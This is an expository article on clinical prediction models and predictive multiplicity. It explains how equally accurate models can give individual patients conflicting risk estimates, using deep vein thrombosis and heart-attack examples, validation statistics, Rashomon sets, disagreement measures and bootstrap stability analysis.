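# Choosing one clinical prediction model among equally accurate ones: what their disagreement means for individual patients

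## Clinical prediction models and the choice of one to deploy

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns a patient's data into an estimated probability, or a yes-or-no class, for a diagnosis or future outcome. Doctors use the result to help decide whom to scan, treat or refer. Researchers publish thousands of these models every year (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*). For many clinical tasks, a developer can build several models that score equally well in testing, but a hospital will normally install only one. Models with equal scores can give the same patient different risk estimates, sometimes different enough to change the patient's care.

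### From a patient's data to a recommendation

The developer chooses the model's inputs, or predictors, which may include age, blood results, examination findings or the pixels of a scan. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use widely, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and a high figure may lead the doctor to suggest a statin. CRASH estimates risk for patients who arrive in hospital with a brain injury. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months. Models that read images often return a class, such as one of several diagnoses, instead of a risk.

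Models differ in how they calculate an output from their inputs. Logistic regression multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, and a neural network passes the data through layers of simple connected units. Whatever the method, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the known outcomes of past patients.

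To act on a predicted probability, a clinic needs a decision threshold, the estimated risk at or above which it offers a test or treatment. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threshold should come from medical reasoning about benefits and harms. Its example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a cancer. In general, choosing a threshold *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false positives per true positive. Reasonable people choose different thresholds, and clinicians from several countries gave values for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%.

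A hypothetical 58-year-old woman has a swollen, tender calf, and her doctor worries that she has deep vein thrombosis (DVT), a blood clot in the leg. The guideline from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, starts with a points score. She gets one point for the swelling and one for the tenderness, and loses two because a strained muscle is at least as likely as DVT. Her score is zero, so she next has a D-dimer test, which checks her blood for traces of clotting. The result is negative, so under the guideline the doctor would tell her that a clot is unlikely.

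Now suppose her clinic uses a prediction model instead, and sends everyone with a risk of 2% or more for an ultrasound scan. With that threshold, the clinic is willing to do 49 needless scans to find one clot. She would have the scan if the clinic used model A, which puts her risk at 2.8%, but would go home if it used model B, which puts it at 1.2%. The clinic has only one of the two models, so neither she nor her doctor sees the other estimate.

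Both numbers come from a real data set. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to the records of 6,087 patients with suspected DVT, of whom 1,146 (19%) had it. Every model used the same six predictors: age, sex, D-dimer, cancer, an earlier DVT, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely. For the patient with ID 195, one version of logistic regression estimated the risk of DVT at 2.8%, a neural network at 1.2% and ordinary logistic regression at 1.1%. The three models performed equally well by the most common measure.

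### How developers score models and keep one

Developers first divide their patient records into three sets. With 10,000 past patients, they might use 6,000 as the training set, to fit the candidate models, and 2,000 as the validation set, to compare them. They hold back the last 2,000, the test set, until the end, then use it to measure how well the chosen model performs on patients whose records played no part in fitting or choosing it. Medical statisticians also use "validation" for the evaluation of a finished model. This validation is internal if the patients come from the same population as the training data, and external if they come from another place, period or setting. ADNEX, for instance, was trained on data from 5,909 patients and later externally validated on 894 others.

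Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with swollen legs, 20 of whom have a clot. A model places 18 of those 20 above the threshold, along with 24 of the 80 without a clot. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with a clot whom it flags, is 18/20, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of patients without a clot whom it does not flag, is 56/80, or 70%. Its accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 74%. A clinic that flagged nobody would have a higher accuracy, 80%, which is one reason accuracy alone is a poor guide when most patients do not have the condition.

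Unlike these three figures, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. Pairing each of the 20 patients who have a clot with each of the 80 without makes 1,600 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the clot has the higher estimated risk. If there are 1,344 such pairs, the AUC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Since only the order of the estimates counts, dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change the AUC, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, but even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. That kind of error can be detected by checking calibration, the agreement between estimated risks and observed frequencies. Of 50 patients with an estimate of about 10%, around five should turn out to have the disease.

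The case of patient 195 shows that models with the same AUC can differ in important ways. The model that gave 2.8% was a ridge regression, which is logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small, and small weights pull all estimates towards the average. None of the 6,087 patients had a ridge estimate below 2%, so at that threshold the clinic would scan everybody. Ordinary logistic regression, with the same AUC of 0.84, would avoid scanning 31% of the patients without a clot and miss about 2% of those with one. A developer could therefore have noticed part of the disagreement over this patient by looking closely at the low end of the risk scale. It is unclear whether equally careful checks would remove all such disagreements.

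*Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a practical guide for clinicians, teaches readers to train five models on one data set, compare their discrimination and calibration, and choose a final model partly by how easily people can interpret it. In the worked example, two of the five have better discrimination than the rest, and both, according to the guide, "would make fine options for a final model". With neural networks, there may be dozens of candidates that differ only in their random starting weights. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, describe the standard rule as deploying the model with the best validation performance, commonly without considering equally valid alternatives. The developer discards the other models, which might have given a patient different predictions.

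### What an individual risk is

Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor can explain a five-year risk of death of 0.3 by telling the patient that, of 100 people with her characteristics, the model leads us to expect 30 to die within five years and 70 to live. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, likewise define an individual's estimated risk as the probability of the event in the subgroup of people with the same predictor values. Nobody can measure this probability in a single patient, who either has the event or does not. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes a simple way to forecast whether Alice will die within a year, which is to choose a group that contains her and is large enough to study, and report the share of its members who died within a year.

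But Alice belongs to many groups. The woman with the swollen leg is 58 and has a negative D-dimer, and the frequency of DVT among such people might be 1%. She may also have spent most of last week in bed, and the frequency among 58-year-olds with a negative D-dimer who did that might be 3%. Both figures would be correct. John Venn recognized this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers call it the reference class problem.

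In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, the physician Stern (2010) uses an example of six patients to show that prediction methods with equally good test scores can still disagree about individuals. Three of the six will have the event. A method divides them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are three ways to choose the two event patients for the high-risk group and three ways to choose the patient without the event who joins them, so nine methods fit this description. All nine have the same calibration and the same discrimination. Yet each patient who will have the event is placed in the high-risk group by six methods and in the low-risk group by three, while each of the other patients is placed in the high-risk group by three and in the low-risk group by six.

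Real models behave in much the same way. Stern reports a comparison by Lemeshow and colleagues of two models that predict death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II, on 11,320 patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their average estimates differed by only one percentage point. But their estimates for the same patient were 10 to 20 points apart for 19.1% of patients and more than 20 points apart for another 19.8%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with three in common, so each patient's two estimates were based on rather different groups of similar patients.

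*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not a problem. Stern advises always stating the condition, as in the probability of a heart attack *given* a particular list of risk factors. This removes the contradiction, because 1% given one list and 3% given another can both be true, but it doesn't tell the clinic which figure to act on. The longest list isn't automatically the right one. Stern notes that models with more risk factors may discriminate better without being any closer to a "true" risk, and a model that discriminates better spreads patients over a wider range of predicted risks, which leaves more room for large disagreements. *On Individual Risk* (2014) takes a position that seems sensible, which is that the problem has no unambiguous solution, but people can often make a reasonable pragmatic choice of group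 and defend it.

### Chance in the outcome and doubt about the model

The reference class cannot explain the two estimates for the swollen leg, however. Models A and B used the same six features, so they estimate the same frequency, and if their estimates differ, at least one is wrong. The 6,087 records are too few to show which. Five of the features have two values each, which makes 32 combinations, and the sixth, age, has about 60 values. That gives 1,920 kinds of patient, with about three records for each, which is not enough to tell a frequency of 1% from one of 3%. A model therefore has to use information from patients who are similar but not the same, and different methods do this differently.

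Two things are therefore uncertain about this woman. The first is whether she is one of the few patients with her features who have a clot. Her doctor would not know this even if he knew the exact frequency of clots among such patients. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues stress that it does not invalidate a prediction, since two patients with identical values in the best possible model may still have different outcomes. The second is the frequency itself, because nobody knows what the best possible model is. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it is why competing models (models for the same task whose overall performance is equal, or too close for the data to rank) can disagree about a patient.

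People often describe the first kind as irreducible and the second as reducible. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, which accounted for 21% of the variation in outcomes with eight predictors. The paper classes the remaining 79% or so as irreducible, but it is irreducible only relative to those eight predictors. A ninth predictor might explain some of what now looks like chance, and would also put each patient into a new reference class.

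### The Rashomon set and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians have long known that many models can fit one data set about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. He gave the example of looking for the best linear regression that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three variables, each time from new random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

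What troubled him was explanation. If one equation rests on variables 3, 8 and 12 and an equally good one on variables 5, 15 and 21, an analyst who reports only the first will mislead people about what matters. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, had the same concern when they gave the idea a formal definition. Let *L* be a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction misses, and let *f*<sub>ref</sub> be a reference model, such as a rule already in use at a hospital. The Rashomon set is then every model *f* in a chosen class for which

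E[*L*(*f*)] ≤ E[*L*(*f*<sub>ref</sub>)] + ε,

where E is the average over the population and ε the tolerance. With the best model as the reference, this is the set of all models whose performance lies within ε of the best.

Models in the set can differ internally and still agree about every patient. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) examines the cases where they disagree. Marx and colleagues start from a baseline classifier, the one with the fewest errors on the training data, and collect all classifiers whose error rate is at most ε higher. They usually set ε above zero because a model with slightly more training errors may do better in use. A prediction problem exhibits predictive multiplicity if any classifier in that collection assigns at least one person in the data a different class than the baseline does. Because one conflicting patient is enough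 to meet this definition, they also define formal measures of how common conflicts are.

Their smallest example, recast for a clinic, has 100 patients and two yes-or-no findings, with 25 patients for each combination. Patients with exactly one finding are ill, and the rest are well. No linear classifier can get all four groups right. The best ones misclassify only one group, which can be any of the four. The four resulting classifiers are all exactly 75% accurate, so the example needs no tolerance for differences in accuracy. Any two of them disagree about 50 patients, and there is no patient on whom all four agree.

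Marx and colleagues wrote about models that predict classes. Most clinical models give probabilities, so whether two of them conflict also depends on the threshold. For another patient in the DVT data, ID 1142, the random forest estimated a risk of 3% and the neural network 37%. Both figures are above the 2% threshold, so the patient would have the scan either way. For patient 195, a gap of less than two percentage points was enough to change the recommendation.

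## Why validation scores leave the choice of model open

Developers usually compare models by accuracy, AUC and calibration. Each of these is an average over many patients, and very different sets of individual predictions can have the same average. Test sets are also often too small to show which of two models with similar scores performs better on average.

### Equal accuracy with conflicting predictions

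Take two models that answer yes or no and have the same error rate, *e*. Let *b* be the share of patients about whom both models are wrong. With only two possible answers, two wrong models give the same answer, so the models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Each model is wrong alone about a share *e* − *b* of the patients, which makes the rate of disagreement

2(*e* − *b*).

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 patients, so each makes 100 errors. If they make the same 100 errors, they agree about everyone. If they have 50 errors in common, they disagree about 100 patients. If their errors are statistically independent, they have about ten in common and disagree about 180 patients. If they have no errors in common, they disagree about 200. Both models are 90% accurate in all four cases, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone how many patients they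 disagree about.

Marx and colleagues prove a similar limit for models whose accuracy differs slightly. If a competing model's error rate is at most ε above the baseline's, the two can disagree about at most 2*e* + ε of the patients, where *e* is the baseline's error rate. The limit is therefore higher when the baseline is less accurate, though real models may not reach it. On one data set about rearrest in the United States, the baseline was wrong about 32.7% of people, so the limit was 66% when ε was 1%. The largest disagreement Marx and colleagues found was 17%.

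### How far retrained networks share their errors

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that two image-recognition networks trained on the same pictures, with only the random starting weights or the order of the data changed, disagreed about as often as either was wrong. In one experiment with 10,000 training pictures, networks with different starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test pictures. If two yes-or-no models with error rate *e* follow this rule of thumb, *b* is *e*/2 and they share half their errors, as in the case with 100 conflicts in the example above.

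Jiang and colleagues also proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate must be equal if the votes of very many retrained copies of a network are calibrated. Votes are calibrated if, among patients whom 70% of the copies label as ill, 70% really are ill, and likewise for every other percentage. Two copies picked at random disagree about a patient in this 70% group with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. One copy picked at random misses, on average, 30% of the group's ill patients and wrongly flags 70% of its healthy ones, so its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42. The same calculation works for every other percentage, so the two rates are equal overall.

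This result holds on average but can fail completely for one patient. If every copy makes the same mistake about her, their disagreement is zero and their error rate is 100%. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which many cases had more disagreement than error and many others had less, with the differences roughly cancelling out.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) reply in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the equality follows almost immediately from such a strong definition of calibration. They also found that the votes become less calibrated as the copies disagree more, which is when a developer would most want to rely on the rule. To check the calibration, the developer needs patients with known outcomes, and she could use those same patients to measure the error rate directly.

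Retrained copies of some medical networks share more than half their errors. Lockfisch and colleagues retrained networks that sort breast ultrasound images into two classes. Copies of one design had an average error rate of 16.1% but disagreed on only 10.0% of the images. By the formula above, they shared about 69% of their errors. Across the study's four designs, this share ranged from 54% to 72%, though these are rough estimates because there were only 156 test images. Judging these networks' accuracy by how often they agree would overestimate it.

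### Test sets that are too small to rank close models

Suppose model C makes 20 errors on a test set of 200 patients and model D makes 30. Their observed error rates are 10% and 15%, but another 200 patients would have given somewhat different figures. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true error rates that fit the observed number of errors. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from about 6% to 15% for C and from about 10% to 21% for D. These intervals overlap, so a developer could not tell from them alone which model is better. D would have to make 41 errors, more than twice as many as C, before the intervals no longer overlapped.

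Comparing intervals in this way is too cautious, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. It also does not use the fact that both models were tested on the same 200 patients. McNemar's test uses this pairing by counting only the conflicts, which are the patients about whom one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each conflict would be as likely to favour C as D.

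C makes 20 errors and D makes 30, but whether the developer can conclude that C is better depends on how many of those errors they share. If they share 15, C alone is wrong about five patients and D alone is wrong about 15. About 4% of sets of 20 coin tosses split at least that unevenly, which is below the customary limit of 5%, so the developer can conclude that C is better. If they share none, C alone is wrong about 20 patients and D alone is wrong about 30. About 20% of sets of 50 tosses split at least that unevenly, so the developer can't rule out that the models are equally accurate.

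In its common approximate form, the test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by the number of conflicts. That gives 100/20 = 5 with 15 shared errors and 100/50 = 2 with none, and significance requires about 3.8. So for a fixed gap in accuracy, the more two models disagree, the harder it is to show which is better. With a gap of ten errors, the exact test reaches significance only if the models disagree about 20 patients or fewer. A clinic therefore has the most trouble ranking two models when the choice between them affects the most patients.

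Lockfisch and colleagues used both methods in their study of 1,500 networks that read medical images. In their comparison, the Clopper–Pearson intervals distinguished only two networks from the best copy of the same design. The best copy of one ultrasound network made 15 errors on the 156 test images, and the intervals would have separated only if another copy had made at least 34.

McNemar's test distinguished many more of the networks. For one design that reads retinal scans, only 18% of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Picking the best of 50 copies probably exaggerates its lead, since some of that lead is luck. When Lockfisch and colleagues instead used the first copy they trained as the reference, 63% of the others were indistinguishable from it. Every group of networks contained some that were indistinguishable from its best copy.

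### What AUC and calibration leave undetermined

AUC and calibration, which use the estimated risks themselves, exclude some models, such as the ridge regression whose estimates would have led to a scan for every patient. But neither measure determines the estimated risk for a particular patient.

One patient's predicted risk has little effect on the AUC. In the earlier test set of 20 patients with a clot and 80 without, a patient without a clot appears in 20 of the 1,600 pairs. If her predicted risk went from the lowest in the test set to the highest, the AUC would fall by 20/1,600, or 0.0125. With 400 clots among 2,000 patients, the same change would lower it by about 0.0006, too little for any developer to notice.

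Calibration compares average predicted risk with observed frequency in groups of patients, so errors within a group can cancel out. If a model overestimates the risk of 25 patients by three percentage points and underestimates the risk of 25 others in the same group by three points, the average is still correct. Smaller groups would reveal more of these errors, but their observed frequencies are less certain.

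Two models can assign the same class to every case and have almost the same scores, yet give one person very different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) shows this with 400 artificial cases, half of them positive. The two models have AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89 and average calibration errors of 17% and 16%, but one case has a risk of 9.3% under one model and 40.0% under the other. A clinic with a treatment threshold of 10% would treat that patient only if it used the model that gives 40.0%. The example would be more convincing if the models were better calibrated, since a careful developer might reject both. Net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at a chosen threshold, is a further criterion, but it too is an average over patients.

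### Underspecification

Models that do equally well on patients from the training population may differ more when a clinic uses them on other patients or with other equipment. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. If those models have learned different things, the developer can't tell from their scores on that data which one will work elsewhere.

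In one example, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting weights for the final stage of training. Their AUCs were similar on the standard test set but varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. There were only 287 of these photographs, against 3,712 in the standard test set, but the small number does not easily explain the extra variation (*p* = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly the same calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

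A similar experiment with ten networks for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. The networks' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the extra variation for all but one of the types tested. D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

Their third medical example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, built from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three kinds of network. All 15 scored similarly, between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of injuries caught.

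Hospital records reflect how staff work as well as the condition of patients. Most patients have their kidney function measured in a routine morning blood test, while staff often order extra tests at other times for patients who need closer watching. A model can pick up on this pattern without learning anything about kidneys. D'Amour and colleagues therefore shifted the recorded times of day in the test data and removed the blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. The scores fell and varied more between versions, although predictions based only on physiology should have changed little. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions at mostly different moments and for different patients. A version trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test data, so a good score does not require this shortcut.

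In the kidney example, the training data allow both better and worse models, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. A fault in the data that affects every high-scoring model is a different problem. Surgeons sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a network trained on such photographs will score best if it uses the ink. Retraining the network would produce the same defect.

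A developer can use extra tests to choose among equally accurate models. For example, a hospital about to buy a new camera could compare the models on photographs from that camera. But extra criteria may still leave more than one model to choose from. When D'Amour and colleagues ran many such tests on language models, a model's result on one test was usually only weakly related to its result on another. Marx and colleagues tried to break the ties in the rearrest data by choosing the model with the smallest difference in accuracy between ethnic groups, but they found 102 competing models within 1% of the best on that criterion as well.

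### What more data would settle

Failing to find a difference between two models does not show that they are equal. If C and D make 20 and 30 errors with none in common, the 95% interval for the difference in their error rates runs from about 2 percentage points in D's favour to 12 points in C's, so C may well be much better. Lockfisch and colleagues describe picking the top scorer from such a group as arbitrary, which seems too strong here, since a developer with nothing else to go on should prefer C. Multiplicity still matters even if the choice is not arbitrary, because the evidence for C is poor and another sample of 200 patients might have favoured D.

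If the same proportions held among 500 test patients, C alone would misclassify about 50 and D alone about 75, and the difference would be statistically significant by McNemar's test. With a large enough test set, a developer could rank almost any two models, except those that tie exactly, such as the four linear classifiers described earlier.

But knowing which model is better on average may help only a little with the patients about whom the models disagree. Suppose a developer has tested two models on a million patients and knows that their error rates are 10% and 11%. If the models disagree about 10% of patients, the better model alone is wrong for about 4.5% of all patients, and the worse model alone for about 5.5%. The better model is therefore right in 55% of the disagreements. This is a reason to choose it, but it is not strong evidence that its prediction is right for any particular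 patient in the disputed group.

Researchers could also collect enough data to check the estimates for particular kinds of patient, such as the woman with the swollen leg. To tell a true frequency of 1% from one of 3%, they would need about 300 patients of her kind. If all 1,920 kinds in that data set were equally common, that would take 576,000 patients, almost a hundred times as many as in the study. The data would help show which of her two estimates was closer to the true frequency, but not whether she had a clot. They also would not settle a disagreement between models that use different predictors.

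It is less clear how much additional training data would help. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of the field, attributes the Rashomon effect partly to developers having only a finite sample from the population, which suggests that larger samples should bring models closer together. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) examines when models trained on independent samples will roughly agree on most inputs. It notes that two models can disagree even after training on the same data if the training involves chance and the type of model allows many solutions, as neural networks do. For these models, a bigger data set alone may not be enough to produce agreement. Even models that agree on most inputs could give conflicting predictions for a minority of patients.

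### Measures of disagreement

Ordinary validation scores do not show where equally accurate models disagree, so researchers have proposed ways to measure the disagreement directly. Some of these measures describe a whole set of patients and others a single patient.

Marx and colleagues define two measures of the first sort. Ambiguity is the share of patients to whom at least one competing model gives a different class from the baseline's. Discrepancy is the largest share of patients whose class would change if the clinic replaced the baseline with a single competing model. For *n* patients,

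ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*h*</sub> 1[*h*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≠ *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)],

discrepancy = max<sub>*h*</sub> (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 1[*h*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≠ *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)],

where *h*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline, *h* ranges over the competing models, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the data of patient *i*, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the four linear classifiers, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy 50%.

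To calculate ambiguity, Marx and colleagues take each person in the data, find the most accurate linear classifier that gives that person the opposite class to the baseline's, and check whether its error rate is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, ambiguity in the rearrest data was 44%, meaning that the choice of model could change the prediction for 44% of people. Discrepancy was 17%, the largest share of people whose predictions could change from replacing the baseline with a single other classifier within the tolerance.

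For models that estimate risks, Watson-Daniels and colleagues define the viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any competing model gives a patient. They also adapt ambiguity and discrepancy, counting a conflict when a competing model's estimate differs from the baseline's by at least a chosen amount. With a tolerance of 1% and a conflict defined as 20 percentage points, ambiguity was 35.3% and discrepancy 3.6% on a mammography data set, compared with 95.8% and 1.2% on an apnoea data set. For almost every patient in the apnoea data, at least one competing model gave a very different estimate from the baseline's, but switching to any one of those models would have changed few patients' estimates by that much.

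Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose two measures for a single patient. The risk range is the width of the central 95% of the risks that a set of competing models gives her. It is less sensitive than the viable prediction range to one extreme model. The flip rate is the share of pairs of models that put her on opposite sides of the decision threshold. If *k* out of *M* models put her at or above it, the flip rate is

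2*k*(*M* − *k*) / [*M*(*M* − 1)].

Terminology varies, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes a similar average over pairs of models as pairwise disagreement.

Suppose ten competing models give a patient risks of 6%, 8%, 9%, 11%, 12%, 13%, 14%, 15%, 17% and 22%, and the threshold for surgery is 10%. Her viable prediction range is 6% to 22%, or 16 percentage points. Her risk range is about 14 points, using the usual interpolation between the ranked values. Seven models put her above the threshold and three below, so 21 (7 × 3) of the 45 pairs of models disagree about surgery, which gives her a flip rate of 0.47.

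Lockfisch and colleagues measure agreement instead of conflict, and they adjust for the agreement that is unavoidable. With ten models and two classes, some pairs must agree, because even a 5–5 split leaves 20 of the 45 pairs in agreement. Adjusted pairwise agreement is

(*P* − *P*<sub>min</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>min</sub>),

where *P* is the share of pairs that agree and *P*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest share possible with that number of models and classes. For the patient with a 7–3 split, *P* is 24/45, or 0.53, and *P*<sub>min</sub> is 20/45, or 0.44. Her adjusted agreement is therefore 0.16. The measure runs from 0 for the most even split to 1 for unanimity.

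| Split of ten models | Flip rate | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9–1 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 8–2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 7–3 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 6–4 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 5–5 | 0.56 | 0 |

These numbers are easy to misjudge without the underlying split. Seven of the ten models agree, but a reader could take an adjusted agreement of 0.16 to mean near-total conflict. A flip rate of 0.47 may seem moderate, but the maximum is 0.56 with ten models and 0.5 with very many. Telling a doctor that seven out of ten models recommend surgery would be clearer.

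The flip rate and the risk range also measure different things. If all ten estimates for the patient were 20 points higher, her risk range would be the same but her flip rate would be zero. Ambiguity counts a patient the same way whether one model in a thousand classifies her differently from the rest or the models are evenly split. It is useful for finding everyone the choice of model could affect, but it does not show how likely a different choice would have been to affect them.

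### How the choice of models changes the measurements

All these measures depend on which models the researcher includes. For the patient with ten estimates, suppose the three models that put her risk below the threshold have slightly worse overall scores than the others. A stricter tolerance would exclude them. Her flip rate would then fall from 0.47 to zero and her adjusted agreement would rise from 0.16 to 1, though neither she nor the remaining models had changed. The range of her risk estimates would narrow less, from about 14 points to 10.

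The same thing happens with real data. Marx and colleagues repeated their analysis of the rearrest data with 1,100 penalized logistic regressions, which an ordinary developer could easily fit, instead of searching through all linear classifiers. Ambiguity fell from 44% to 10% and discrepancy from 17% to 7%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical models, widened the comparison instead. Comparing a random forest with logistic regression flagged 5.7% of patient subgroups, while comparing every pair among five models flagged 42.4%. Some of that increase may be spurious, because not all five models were within the tolerance set in advance. The results also varied with the sample, with almost no correlation (0.03) between the subgroup rankings in the validation and test data.

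The number of competing models is a poor guide to how much they disagree. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks, varying one source of chance at a time. Varying the starting weights left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the order of the data, but those networks often disagreed more. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that what matters is how much the models' predictions overlap, and that worst-case measures can overstate the problem.

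Researchers also have to choose which score the tolerance applies to. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found the widest viable ranges when they admitted models with nearly the best loss in the apnoea data, and nearly the best AUC in the mammography data. AUC makes sense for a clinic that mainly wants to rank patients, but loss is often easier to compute with.

Many researchers set the tolerance at 1%. Marx and colleagues recommend basing it on the uncertainty about how well the models will perform on new patients, which is easier to defend. Lockfisch and colleagues did this with the Clopper–Pearson intervals. For one network design, the tolerance was 12 percentage points on the 156 ultrasound images but only 0.7 points on 3,421 images of blood cells, partly because the second test set was larger and partly because the task was easier. Under this rule, a hospital with few test patients will accept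 more models as equally accurate, and may well report more disagreement, than a larger hospital using the same software.

A reported flip rate or ambiguity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models were compared, which score was used and how large a difference in score was allowed. Low figures need particular care because, as Marx and colleagues warn, a convenient collection of models can reveal predictive multiplicity but cannot rule it out. The models that would have disagreed may never have been trained.

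## Disagreement between copies of one model retrained on new samples or new random seeds

The simplest models to compare are copies that one developer could have produced using the same predictors, type of model and fitting method, so that they differ only by chance. The training patients could differ, because a study that recruited in other months would have enrolled different people. The random seed could also differ. This number determines the random parts of training, such as a neural network's starting weights.

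A developer can get a second deployable model by retraining with a new random seed. She rarely has a second sample of patients, so she has to estimate how much a model trained on one might differ from hers.

### Repeating the development on resampled patients

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend estimating this disagreement with the bootstrap, which treats the available patients as if they were the population. Suppose a developer has 500 patients. She draws 500 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some patients appear two or three times and about 37% do not appear at all. She then builds a model on this sample, repeating every step that produced the original, including any selection of predictors and any tuning. She uses the new model to estimate the risk of each of the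 original 500 patients. After at least 200 rounds, every patient has one estimate from the original model and 200 or more from its bootstrap copies.

A prediction instability plot shows each patient's original estimate on the horizontal axis and her bootstrap estimates on the vertical axis. The points lie close to the diagonal if the training sample hardly affects the estimates, and spread further above and below it the more the sample matters. Riley and Collins also calculate the average gap between a patient's bootstrap estimates and her original one. For a patient with an original risk of 20% and bootstrap estimates of 14%, 18%, 23% and 29%, the gaps are 6, 2, 3 and 9 percentage points, and the average is 5.

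They call this average the mean absolute prediction error, but it measures only disagreement with the original model, since nobody knows the patient's true risk. For a similar reason, they decline to call the central 95% of the bootstrap estimates a confidence interval. A narrow range shows that the method gives nearly the same estimate each time, but that estimate could still be wrong, for example if the method leaves out an important predictor and so every copy does too.

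### The same heart attack model from 40,830 patients and from 500

GUSTO-I tested clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack. Of the 40,830 patients in its data set, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. In the "multiverse" paper, Riley and colleagues fitted their eight-predictor model of these deaths to all the patients, and then separately to a random 500 of them. They used the lasso, a form of logistic regression that shrinks the weights and can drop weak predictors. Then they made 500 bootstrap copies of each version.

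With all 40,830 patients, someone whose original estimate was 20% had bootstrap estimates from about 15% to 25%. With 500 patients, the range was about 0% to 80%. The average gap across all patients rose by less, from 0.28 to 2.3 percentage points, because most had low risks that could not vary much in absolute terms.

The AUC gave no warning of this. It was 0.80 for the model fitted to everyone and 0.82 for the one fitted to 500 patients, and 95% of the small-sample bootstrap models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. A developer who saw only the AUCs might even have preferred the model from the smaller sample. (Its score came from the patients used to fit it, which tends to flatter a model, especially a small-sample one.)

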